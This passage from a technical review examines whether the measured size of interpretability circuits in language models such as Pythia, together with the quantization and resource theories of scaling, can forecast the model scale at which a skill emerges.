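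Individual heads were less stable. One head in Pythia-160m began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. When some heads lost a function, others took it over, and performance did not drop. A circuit can therefore gain or lose nodes between two checkpoints without any change in the skill or the algorithm.

The skills also appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. In most models, the heads that continue repeated sequences formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy names formed between 2 and 8 billion. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it only about as fast as Pythia-160m. All the models except Pythia-70m performed about equally well by the end of training.

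As models grew from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their circuits tended to gain nodes while performance stayed level. A rising node count over this range is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is getting closer to a skill or better at it.

### How a share can fall while a count rises

Bayat Makou and colleagues report their main results as shares. On their copying task, the average circuit kept 30.9% of the model's edges in Pythia-70m and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b, but the number of edges kept rose. The figures below are averages over the 15 circuits for each model. The last column is the reported share of heads that take part multiplied by the number of heads.

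| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible edges | Edges kept | Share kept | Heads taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 41 of 48 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 98 of 144 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 215 of 384 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 79 of 128 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 170 of 384 |

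From the smallest model to the largest, the number of possible edges rises 61-fold, while the number kept rises 5.6-fold. The share of edges kept therefore falls by a factor of about 11 (61/5.6), from 30.9% to 2.8%.

The number of possible edges rises so fast because almost every node connects to every later one. A model with *n* nodes has roughly *n*²/2 edges, so doubling the nodes quadruples the edges. Pythia-70m has 54 heads and MLPs, and Pythia-1.4b has 408, about 7.56 times as many. Squaring that ratio gives about 57, close to the actual 61-fold increase in edges. A circuit's share of edges will fall in a larger model unless the circuit grows as fast as the square of the number of nodes. The share can therefore fall whether the circuit shrinks, stays the same size or grows considerably.

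Pythia-1b breaks both trends because it has only an eighth as many possible edges as Pythia-410m. From Pythia-410m to Pythia-1b, the circuit's share of possible edges doubles even though its number of edges falls by three quarters.

### The same models at the same tolerance

The counts in this table still aren't suitable for fitting a trend line, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate ACDC tolerance for each model. They narrowed the candidate tolerances partly by the range of circuit sizes they expected for that model, then picked one by hand. The sizes therefore partly reflect the researchers' expectations.

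In their robustness checks, they also recorded each model's number of edges at the next looser and next tighter tolerance. This allows a better comparison, because all the tolerances come from one scale and results from different models can be matched by tolerance. Each figure below comes from a single run on the mixed set of words, and the models are ordered by number of possible edges, not parameters.

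| Model | Possible edges | Tolerance 0.0016 | Tolerance 0.00063 | Tolerance 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 436 | 590 | – |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 939 | 1,425 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 904 | 1,396 | 2,138 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | – | 2,073 | 3,444 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 1,197 | 2,097 | 3,770 |

At equal tolerances, circuit size follows the number of possible edges much more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has six times as many parameters as Pythia-160m but a similar number of possible edges, and their circuits are almost the same size at both tolerances they share. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical layouts, and so the same number of possible edges. Pythia-1.4b has more parameters because it is twice as wide, meaning that each node reads and writes a vector with twice as many entries. Its circuit looked a third smaller than Pythia-410m's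 at the tolerances chosen for each model, but at equal tolerances it is larger, by 1% in one case and 9% in the other.

On the copying task, much of the apparent growth seems to come from larger models having more heads and layers to count. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the same tolerance does not guarantee the same faithfulness. At a tolerance of 0.00063, the circuit's output differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.28 in Pythia-160m and 0.50 in Pythia-1.4b. Reaching 0.28 in Pythia-1.4b would require a larger circuit. The searches also used fewer examples in larger models, from 256 in the two smallest down to 64 in Pythia-1.4b, because of memory limits.

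On subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the average circuit grows with each increase in parameters, including at Pythia-1b. The edge counts, from the smallest model to the largest, are 30, 99, 133, 151 and 386. Here too the tolerances differ, which exaggerates the growth. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a tolerance two steps looser for Pythia-70m than for the three middle models, and one step tighter for Pythia-1.4b. If tolerance affects circuit size as it did on the copying task, a common tolerance would give about 60 edges for the smallest model and 215 for the largest, a three- to fourfold increase instead of a 13-fold one.

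The three middle models need no adjustment. On agreement, Pythia-1b's circuit has 151 edges and Pythia-160m's has 99, although Pythia-1b has slightly fewer edges available. So something other than the number of available edges made the agreement circuit larger, unlike the copying circuit. Two tasks and five models are too few to show which result is more typical.

### Circuits that shrink as the model grows

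The clearest case of circuits shrinking as models grow comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained weight-sparse transformers. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss on each of 20 simple Python tasks, and averaged the number of edges across tasks.

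At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted the training text equally well. In one sparse model, nine edges between 12 nodes were enough to choose the quotation mark that closes a string. These nodes are single neurons and channels, so the numbers are not comparable with the Pythia counts, but the sparse and dense circuits were measured in the same units and to the same standard. The difference between them shows that the number of connections a skill requires depends heavily on how the model was trained, even when two models are equally good overall.

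Gao and colleagues also varied model size by widening the models without changing the number of layers. When they held the number of nonzero weights constant, wider models had a lower overall loss and smaller circuits. A wider model can represent everything a narrower one can, and it spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections. When they kept the width fixed and allowed more nonzero weights, the loss also improved, but the circuits grew.

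Both changes produce a more capable model, but one shrinks circuits and the other enlarges them, so circuit size has no single relationship to overall loss. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so developers are unlikely to build leading models this way, and the result doesn't predict how circuit size changes in ordinary model families. It does show that circuits don't have to grow with the model.

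### Four causes of a change in size

At least four things can make a measured circuit larger in a larger model, and they have different implications for a forecast.

A circuit may grow simply because a larger model has more units to count. If a larger model divides the same computation among twice as many heads, its circuit will contain more heads. The pairs of Pythia models with similar numbers of edges suggest that this explains much of the growth on the copying task. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained much simpler three-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that a related measure, the size of the largest group of neurons with correlated activity, grew in proportion to the size of the network. They did not use ablation to find these groups, which may therefore include neurons that the task does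 not need. The best way to check this explanation is to compare models that have the same number of layers and heads but different widths.

Redundancy is another possible explanation. Tigges and colleagues favour it for their node counts, writing that in larger models more heads take on the same roles and that heads do not necessarily become more specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches agreed on a much smaller share of their edges in larger models, which fits this explanation because more interchangeable edges would lead to less agreement. The effect of redundancy on the count depends on whether the redundant heads each contribute to the score or sit idle as backups. Suppose one head in a small model adds 2 points to the score, four heads in a large model add half a point each, and the circuit must reach 1.6 points in both. The small model then needs one head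 and the large model needs all four. If the large model instead had one head that added 2 points and three idle backups, its smallest circuit would still have one head, though an imperfect search might include some of the backups.

Size can also rise because the circuit has to do the task better. Under a relative threshold, a more accurate model needs a more accurate circuit, and Gao and colleagues found that reaching a lower loss took more edges. Accuracy probably explains little of the growth that Tigges and colleagues saw above 160 million parameters, since final performance was about the same, but it may explain why Pythia-70m had so few nodes. An absolute threshold removes this cause, although the level chosen still matters. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compared a standard model with one trained adversarially (on inputs altered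 to cause mistakes). The two models had identical sets of nodes and edges, and their circuits for indirect object identification were the same size at 85% faithfulness but differed at 90% and 95%. A trend measured at one threshold could therefore look different at another, even when the models have the same number of units.

Finally, the larger model may use a different algorithm, which could make the circuit larger or smaller. This is the most serious problem for extrapolation, because measurements of the old algorithm may not apply to the new one. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since the main steps of indirect object identification were the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Pythia-160m's circuit lacked the heads dedicated to detecting duplicate words that circuits in other models had, so some of the growth on this task may come from an added component. Tigges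 and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

Only the last two causes relate directly to what the model can do. A circuit can grow indefinitely from extra units or redundancy without any change in the skill.

### Which measure to plot

The trend line should use the number of units needed to reach a fixed absolute standard, because this is closest to the required size that the forecasting rule uses. A share of edges is unsuitable because its denominator grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it mostly reflects how designers divided the model into layers and heads. The number of units used still depends on how many are available, so the models in the series should share a layout as far as possible, and researchers should report both numbers. They should also measure each circuit at several levels of performance and average over several late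 checkpoints.

None of the three main studies compares circuit sizes across ordinary models at a fixed task loss. Tigges and colleagues used a relative threshold and a search limit that grew with the model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used different tolerances for different models. Gao and colleagues held the task loss fixed, but their scaling results are for weight-sparse models. The equal-tolerance comparison on the copying task is probably the nearest substitute, but it has only one run per point.

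The choice of tasks is a larger limitation, because Tigges and colleagues picked skills that even small models could learn. On the copying task, every Pythia model from 160 million parameters up got at least 92.9% of answers right for every set of words, and on agreement all five models chose the right verb form at least 90% of the time. The only skills that emerge within either series are copying and indirect object identification. Both appear between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, so only one model is too small to have them. These trends describe how models of different sizes carry out skills they already have, and give almost no information about how a circuit changes as models approach the size at which a skill first appears.

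## Why circuit size might determine when a skill appears

The third step of the forecast requires a rule for converting circuit size into an emergence scale. Two theories of how networks divide their capacity among skills each lead to such a rule. In the quantization model, a larger network learns additional skills, and each skill's circuit has a fixed size. In the resource model, every skill gets more neurons as the network grows. Under both theories, the emergence scale depends on the size of the skill's own circuit and on how much capacity the network uses for everything else it learns.

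### Learning skills one at a time

In the quantization model, which the background section introduced, a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge, or quanta, starting with the most useful. Michaud and colleagues assume that the *k*-th piece helps with a share of predictions given by the power law

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(*α*+1),

where *α* is a positive constant. In what follows, each piece is a skill with its own circuit.

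Suppose a network has learned the first *n* skills, and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The loss it could still remove is then proportional to the combined frequency of the later skills, which is approximately *n*^−*α*/*α*. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A model with *N* parameters then has room for about *N*/*C* skills, so its removable loss falls as *N*^−*α*. Across six Pythia models they measured an exponent of 0.083, which means that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 6%.

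Under the same assumptions, the *k*-th skill appears when the model has room for *k* skills, at *N* = *Ck*. A skill's place in the order depends on its frequency *p*, so *N* is proportional to *p*^(−1/(*α*+1)). With *α* at 0.083, a skill ten times rarer appears in a model about 8.4 times larger. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalise this by letting the number of learned skills grow as *N*^*γ*, with *γ* at most 1, because real networks may use their parameters inefficiently. If *γ* were 0.5, a skill twice as far down the order would need a model four times as large.

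Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. Each subtask has its own set of three bits among the remaining 100, and the network must determine whether an odd or even number of those three are on. They set *α* to 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

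The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but each subtask had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. This size was generally smaller for more common subtasks. The measured exponent did not fully match the theory, as it was lower than *α* when *α* was small and higher when *α* was large. The researchers suggest that increasing a network's size may make it easier to train as well as adding capacity. The results for network size were noisier than those for the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

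The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens drops at a single model size, as expected if the prediction depends on one skill. On most tokens, it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these predictions polygenic, like traits that depend on many genes. Adding three-digit numbers may likewise require several quanta, in which case a model can do it only once it has learned all of them. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that a smooth process without discrete units may explain gradual improvement more simply.

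### When circuits differ in size

The equal cost *C* is a simplification, and dropping it changes the emergence scale. Let *c*ⱼ be the size of the circuit for the *j*-th skill in the order of learning, and suppose that the circuits do not overlap. The model needs room for every earlier skill as well as the new one, so skill *k* appears at roughly

*N*ₖ = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ.

Suppose nine skills with circuits of 50 units each come before a tenth with a circuit of 20. The tenth appears at 470 units, the total for all ten circuits. If its circuit were twice as large, it would appear at 490, only 4% higher. But a skill with a circuit of 200 units would appear at 200 if it came first. So we can't tell from the size of a skill's own circuit when the skill appears, or even which of two skills appears earlier.

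Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) show this in a simple case in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They trained networks on a single sparse parity subtask and found that about four hidden neurons per skill fitted the results. They then used five such subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In their mathematical model, the network assigns neurons to subtasks in order of frequency. The first subtask takes neurons 1 to 4, the second takes 5 to 8, and the network has all five skills at 20 neurons. At 14 neurons, it has three complete skills and half of the fourth.

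These predictions matched the average behaviour of the trained networks. Five circuits of equal size therefore appeared at five different network sizes, the largest five times the smallest. Individual networks varied a lot, and some used neurons for a rare subtask before a more common one. The problem suits the theory unusually well, since all the subtasks are equally hard and the mathematical model rules out overlap between them. Even so, the study comes close to the proposed forecast on a very small scale, because a size requirement measured on one skill predicted the network sizes at which the others would appear.

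The sum also depends on what determines the order. Michaud and colleagues rank skills by how much they reduce the loss. If circuits differ in size, a network with limited capacity would do better to rank them by loss reduction per unit of circuit, much as someone packing a small bag might choose items by their value for the space they take up. A large circuit then delays a skill twice, by adding to the sum and by moving the skill further down the order. If the other skills have equal sizes and follow the same power law, and the skill is far down the order, its emergence scale is approximately proportional to

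(*c*/*p*)^(1/(*α*+1)),

where *c* is the size of its circuit and *p* its frequency. Doubling the size has the same effect as halving the frequency. With *α* at 0.083, either change makes the emergence scale about 1.9 times as large. Nothing guarantees that training finds this efficient order.

If circuits overlap, the model needs room for each shared component only once, so the total may be far smaller than the sum of the circuits' sizes. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks and found that overlap is common when the components counted are attention heads and MLPs.

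Skills may also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization hypothesis usually treats skills as independent, additive contributions, and Michaud and colleagues themselves say that a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense. A skill that reuses another skill's circuit needs only the extra components, but it cannot appear before that other skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites several studies that support such an order, including one in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

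### Giving every skill a share

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, start from a different picture. In their theory, a network performs every subtask with more or less error, and the error falls as more neurons work on it. Let *N* now be the number of neurons in the model, and *f* the share of them that it gives to one subtask. The first hypothesis is that a subtask's error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it. The second is that *f* stays constant as the network gets wider. Together they give

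error = *c*/(*fN*),

where *c* is a constant that is larger for harder subtasks.

If the largest tolerable error is *ε*, the required size is *c*/*ε* neurons. The allocated size is *fN*. The two are equal when

*N* = *c*/(*fε*),

so the emergence scale is the required size divided by the share. Song and colleagues do not derive this scale, but it follows directly from their two hypotheses, and it makes precise the rule suggested in the background section, that a skill appears once a model devotes as many components to it as it requires. For example, if *c* is 2 and the tolerable error is 0.01, the skill requires 200 neurons. A model that gives it 1% of its neurons reaches that number at 20,000 neurons. Nothing sudden happens at this size, because the error declines smoothly.

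The evidence for the first hypothesis comes mainly from a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that learned to compute *x*². Training minimised the error, multiplied by a coefficient, plus a penalty on the size of the network's weights. This left some neurons inactive. As Song and colleagues raised the coefficient, more neurons became active, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of active neurons. For most of the other functions they tried, the error eventually followed the same rule, often after first falling faster.

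For the second hypothesis, they trained a network to square two inputs at once and weighted errors on the first three times as heavily as errors on the second. The network used about 2.35 times as many neurons for the first task, and this ratio stayed nearly constant over a wide range of training settings. No neuron contributed to both tasks. They also trained a network with four hidden layers to compute the distance between two points, which requires adding two squares and then taking a square root. The first three layers appeared to compute the sum and the last one the root. The number of active neurons grew in all four layers together, and the error eventually fell in inverse proportion to the total number of active neurons.

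The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers kept the network's width fixed and changed the weight on the error, which may not have the same effect as widening the network. They therefore did not directly test whether the shares stay the same as a network widens. They do give a theoretical argument for constant shares. If a network minimises its total error with a limited number of neurons, the best division between two tasks has the same ratio at every size. But for their two squaring tasks, this calculation gives a ratio of √3, or about 1.7, not 2.35. It is also unclear how to count a skill's share in large models, where single neurons often take part in several computations.

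### What each theory predicts for circuit size

Researchers could test the two theories by plotting allocated size against model size on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent of the trend. At a slope of 1, for instance, a model twice as large has a circuit twice as large.

| | Quantization model | Resource model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of making the model larger | It learns more skills | Every skill gets more neurons |
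| Allocated size | Fixed once the model has the skill | *fN* |
| Slope against neurons | 0 | 1 |
| Slope against parameters | 0 | About 1/3 |
| Emergence scale | Combined size of all circuits up to and including the skill's own | Required size divided by share |

Song and colleagues derive the slope of one third from three assumptions about language models: the number of neurons available for skills grows in proportion to the model's width, developers increase depth in proportion to width, and the number of parameters is roughly width squared times depth. The parameter count then grows as the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons for a skill takes eight times as many parameters. If developers increased only the width, the slope would be one half. The same reasoning implies that loss falls as the parameter count to the power −1/3, close to the −0.34 reported for the Chinchilla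 models. Song and colleagues note that this agreement could be a coincidence.

The comparison can distinguish the two theories only with a suitable sufficiency threshold. At a fixed absolute threshold, both predict that circuit size stays constant as models grow. In the quantization model the circuit has one size, and in the resource model the required size, *c*/*ε*, is the same for every model. The predictions differ under a relative threshold close to the full model's score, because a circuit must then include most of the neurons that contribute. The comparison still assumes that part of a large circuit performs as well as a small circuit trained on its own, which may be false.

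The size of the subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia had a slope of about 0.4 against parameter count after a rough correction for tolerance, which is closer to the resource model's prediction. However, those measurements counted edges between heads and MLPs, while the resource model is about neurons.

The way to forecast a skill depends on which theory is right. In the resource model, a model that falls short of the criterion already contains a smaller version of the circuit, so researchers can measure how it grows. In the quantization model, a model without the skill has no circuit for it, and in models with the skill the circuit no longer grows. Researchers then couldn't forecast the skill from a trend in its own circuit and would have to estimate the combined size of the circuits that come before it.

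### Measuring required capacity in other ways

Circuit searches give only an upper bound on required size, so independent estimates are useful. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made one in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* by training many small language models on knowledge graphs, collections of facts that link pairs of entities. The models had to infer missing facts from those they had seen. For example, from the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father, a model could infer that A is C's grandfather. The researchers looked for the smallest model that reached the best achievable loss on the missing facts.

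They compared this size with graph search entropy, a measure of the graph's complexity. It equals the number of entities multiplied by the average information, in bits, in each step of a random walk through the graph. The smallest adequate model grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, so a model could reason over at most about 0.008 bits per parameter. A linear fit accounted for 85% of the variation in model size across artificial graphs and came close to the right size for a real graph with 14,505 entities. Other researchers had earlier found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, about 250 times as much, although the two studies measured information differently.

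This is useful for forecasting because researchers can calculate the entropy from the data before they train any models. But the models learned only the graph, so the figure describes a model that uses all its capacity for one skill. If a general model used 1% of its parameters for the same reasoning, it would need to be 100 times as large, according to the resource model's rule for emergence scale. Wang, Tan and colleagues also replaced entity names with random numbers. They expect models to need fewer parameters for natural language, where word meanings provide clues.

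A second estimate shows how required capacity depends on the structure of a task. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained one-layer transformers to decide whether one symbol implies another through a chain of intermediate steps. They varied the number of separate chains and the number of symbols in each, and measured how wide the network had to be to fit the training data accurately. The number of chains it could fit grew as the square of its width. Its parameter count also grows as the square of its width, so each extra chain requires a roughly fixed number of parameters, as the quantization model assumes.

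When the network answered directly, the longest chain it could handle grew in proportion to its width, so doubling the length took about four times as many parameters. When the network first listed the symbols in the chain, that length grew only as the square root of the width, so doubling it took about 16 times as many. The model size a skill requires therefore depends partly on whether the model answers at once or writes out intermediate steps, and a forecaster would have to specify which.

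Architecture may matter too. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a language model that combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which update a running summary of the text. It can perform some computations that theorists think are impossible for a pure transformer with a fixed number of layers, such as tracking swaps between variables over a sequence of any length. The paper uses the quantization model to argue that the hybrid can learn a larger proportion of the skills in its training data, which should change the constants in the scaling law but not its exponents. Experiments on models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters were consistent with this. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, and the constant for data was about 12% lower in the hybrid, but the constant for model size barely changed. This suggests that the hybrid needs less data, but there is little evidence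 that it needs fewer parameters for each skill.

### Does frequency matter more than size?

One objection to this approach is that a skill's frequency in the training data affects the scale at which it emerges more than circuit size does. The best evidence comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which points out that small models often fail to learn a task from a mixture even when they could learn it separately. These models have enough capacity for the task but use it for something else.

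Huang and colleagues first studied a network that learns 32 regression tasks through a shared layer of limited width. Each task consists of features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to the task. They prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility across all tasks. A rare task's feature is therefore kept only if it has a higher utility than the common-task feature it would replace. Suppose the common features have utilities of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the rare feature has a utility of 1/10,000. The network then needs a width of about 100 to keep the rare feature. If the rare task were four times as common, a width of about 50 would be enough, although the feature takes up one unit of width either way.

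Complexity also matters in this theory. If a task depends on many features of similar importance, each contributes little and has low utility, so the network needs more width to keep them all. This resembles the version of the quantization model in which the network ranks skills by loss reduction per unit of circuit.

The theory also explains why a small network can keep failing at a task however long it trains. The network learns a little from each example of a rare task, but training on common tasks overwrites that progress before the next example arrives. A wider network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only weak updates, and progress on the rare task accumulates. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept a task's overall frequency constant but delivered the examples in batches separated by longer gaps. Longer gaps harmed learning in all the networks, especially narrow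 ones.

They then trained language models from the OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text into which they had inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The frequency of these examples ranged from about one in ten batches to a thousand or more per batch. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The researchers also examined the neurons most involved in the comparison task. Training on ordinary text often pushed these neurons along the direction that mattered for the task in the model with 20 million parameters, but had almost no effect along that direction in the model with 1 billion.

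These experiments show that the same task can emerge at a different scale when its frequency changes, but they don't show that frequency matters more than circuit size. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in the language models because they found the complexity of natural tasks hard to define, and they did not search for the smallest sufficient circuits.

The resource model suggests how the two factors combine. Suppose a network divides its neurons among subtasks so as to minimise its total error, weighted by how often each subtask occurs. The share of each subtask is then proportional to √(*pc*), and its emergence scale is proportional to

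√(*c*/*p*).

As in the quantization model with an efficient order, when a skill appears depends on its circuit size divided by its frequency, so doubling the size has the same effect as halving the frequency. Whichever varies more between skills will therefore explain more of the differences in when they appear. Huang and colleagues used frequencies that differ by a factor of at least 10,000, chosen to match those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text. In Pythia-70m, the circuits for copying and for subject–verb agreement differ in size by a factor of about 14, partly because of different tolerances. If these ranges are typical, frequency probably explains most of the differences in when skills appear.

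Researchers can forecast when a single skill will appear without knowing its frequency, as long as all the models are trained on the same data. The frequency is then the same for every model, and its effect is already part of the share *f*, which researchers can measure in the small models. If the developer changes the data for the larger model, the forecast will be wrong even if every circuit measurement was correct. Under the square-root rule, for example, making a skill four times as common halves its emergence scale and leaves its required size unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

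A skill can also be too rare for a network of any size to learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, *τ*, to learn a skill. With *D* training examples, it learns the *k*-th skill only if *Dp*ₖ, the expected number of examples of that skill, is at least *τ*. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this idea to repeated training on the same text, where extra passes do not supply new rare skills. Zou and colleagues treat model size, data and training time as separate limits, with the tightest one determining the loss. If data is the tightest limit, a forecast based on circuit size would predict a skill that does not appear. The data limit is probably less strict in practice because, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks learn more from the same data.

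A competing forecast could use frequency instead of circuit size. Michaud and colleagues suggest predicting future capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help a model predict its training text. Researchers could fit a curve to the frequencies and emergence scales of skills that have already appeared, then use it for a new skill. Examples of a natural task are hard to count because they take many forms in ordinary text, so Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks instead. To compare the two approaches, researchers could use the same method to insert tasks of several difficulties, each at several frequencies, into the training data of one model family. They could then check whether circuit sizes in the small models improve on predictions from frequency alone.

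## Measuring a skill that small models do not yet have

Forecasters care most about skills that small models lack, but a circuit search needs a model that already has the skill. If a model fails at a task, a circuit that faithfully reproduces its behaviour also fails. The smallest circuit sufficient for the skill is therefore undefined in the small models that the forecast relies on. Researchers could instead measure easier versions of the skill, measure its component skills, or count features that form before the skill works. Each approach has some supporting evidence.

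### What a search finds in a model that fails

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on multiple-choice questions that could be answered without factual knowledge, by finding the option that matched a given word. Only the model with 70 billion parameters did well. The smaller models had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but not how to pick the right one, so their loss was the same as for a random guess among the four letters, ln 4 or about 1.39.

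Suppose a researcher looks for the multiple-choice circuit in one of these smaller models and scores it by the probability of the right letter. The full model scores 0.25. With a relative threshold of 80% of the full model's score, a circuit needs only 0.20, so a circuit that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters passes. The search has then found the circuit for answering with a letter, which is only one component of the skill. With an absolute threshold of 0.9, the full model fails, and the search will probably find nothing. Part of the model could still pass if the components outside it suppress the right answer, but researchers can't rely on that.

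Faithfulness also becomes unreliable when a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The model scores about the same on clean and corrupted inputs, so under patching the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. If the denominator is 0.05, a random error of 0.05 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 100 percentage points.

For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) advise in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses its mechanism. GPT-2 small got 92% of their indirect object questions right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions, 10% of subtractions and none of the additions. Poor performance can be easy to miss when it is less extreme. On the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuits in Pythia-70m looked faithful because they kept 80% to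 89% of the full model's accuracy, but they got only 24% to 55% of answers right.

Sometimes a small model lacks a skill only by chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that at some model sizes, only some of the Pythia runs they tested could continue a repeated sequence. The successful runs should contain a complete circuit to measure. Training more copies of each small model could therefore extend the measurements to smaller sizes, although the successful runs may have unusual circuits. This doesn't help at sizes where every run fails.

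### Easier versions of the skill

Many skills have easier and harder versions. A model that can't add eight-digit numbers may be able to add two-digit ones, and researchers can measure the circuit it uses to do so. They would plot the required circuit size against difficulty and extend the curve to the version that the model lacks. If the circuits for one, two and three digits needed 20, 35 and 50 units, each extra digit would add 15 units, and eight digits should need 125.

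Tong and colleagues found a regular relationship of this kind between the length of a chain of reasoning and the number of parameters it required. The approach assumes that a harder version of the task needs more of the same computation. If the model switches to another method as the task gets harder, the sizes measured before the switch may be of little help in predicting those after it.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested this assumption on addition in Gemma-2-2B. Each of the two numbers had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 versions of the task. For each version, Sun ranked all of the model's connections, more than 79,000, by their estimated importance. A high correlation between two rankings means the model relies on much the same connections for both versions.

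With a correlation of at least 0.6 as the test for a shared circuit, the 64 versions fell into about five groups:

- both numbers have the same number of digits;
- their lengths differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, but it dropped steeply between some neighbouring versions in different groups, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven. Swapping a long number and a short one could also change accuracy by more than 20%, although the sum is the same.

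This suggests extrapolating only within a group, but where the groups end depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.4, all 64 versions belong to one group, and most of the separate groups appear as the cut-off rises from 0.58 to 0.79. Different connections may also carry out the same procedure, as Sun acknowledges and Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia. Low correlations may therefore lead us to overestimate the number of methods the model uses.

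The smooth decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the groups, and they explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy, but each curve has three adjustable constants and covers at most eight versions of the task. The formula includes the model's accuracy on one-digit sums, about 95%, but any other value would fit equally well because one of the constants multiplies the exponent and can compensate. The curves therefore do not show that performance on the easiest version predicts performance on harder ones. They also describe accuracy in only one model. Sun's circuits have no size, because every connection receives an importance score and none is left out.

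Seemingly trivial changes to a task can also change the circuit a model uses. In a logical expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets never changes the answer. But phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, used measurably different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. A forecaster who ranks versions of a task by apparent difficulty could fail to notice that the model uses different circuits for different versions.

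Performance on easier versions of a task can fall as models grow. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty and measured how much confidence models placed in the right answers. Below the scale at which the overall score jumps, performance on the easiest questions rose and then fell, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. A trend fitted only to easy questions could therefore slope downwards shortly before the jump. The study's forecasting method fits separate curves to easy and hard questions. However, Berti and colleagues point out that it uses past results to set the difficulty levels and the threshold, which may limit its value for new tasks.

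### Component skills

A second approach breaks the missing skill into simpler ones that the small models already have. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), this requires that the breakdown be valid and that the component skills develop predictably. Steady progress on the components can then produce a jump on the whole task, just as steady progress in per-token accuracy can produce a jump in the exact-match score.

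*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the broadest evidence on whether skills develop in such an order. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that chain simple operations. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with capitalizing it. They tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy threshold.

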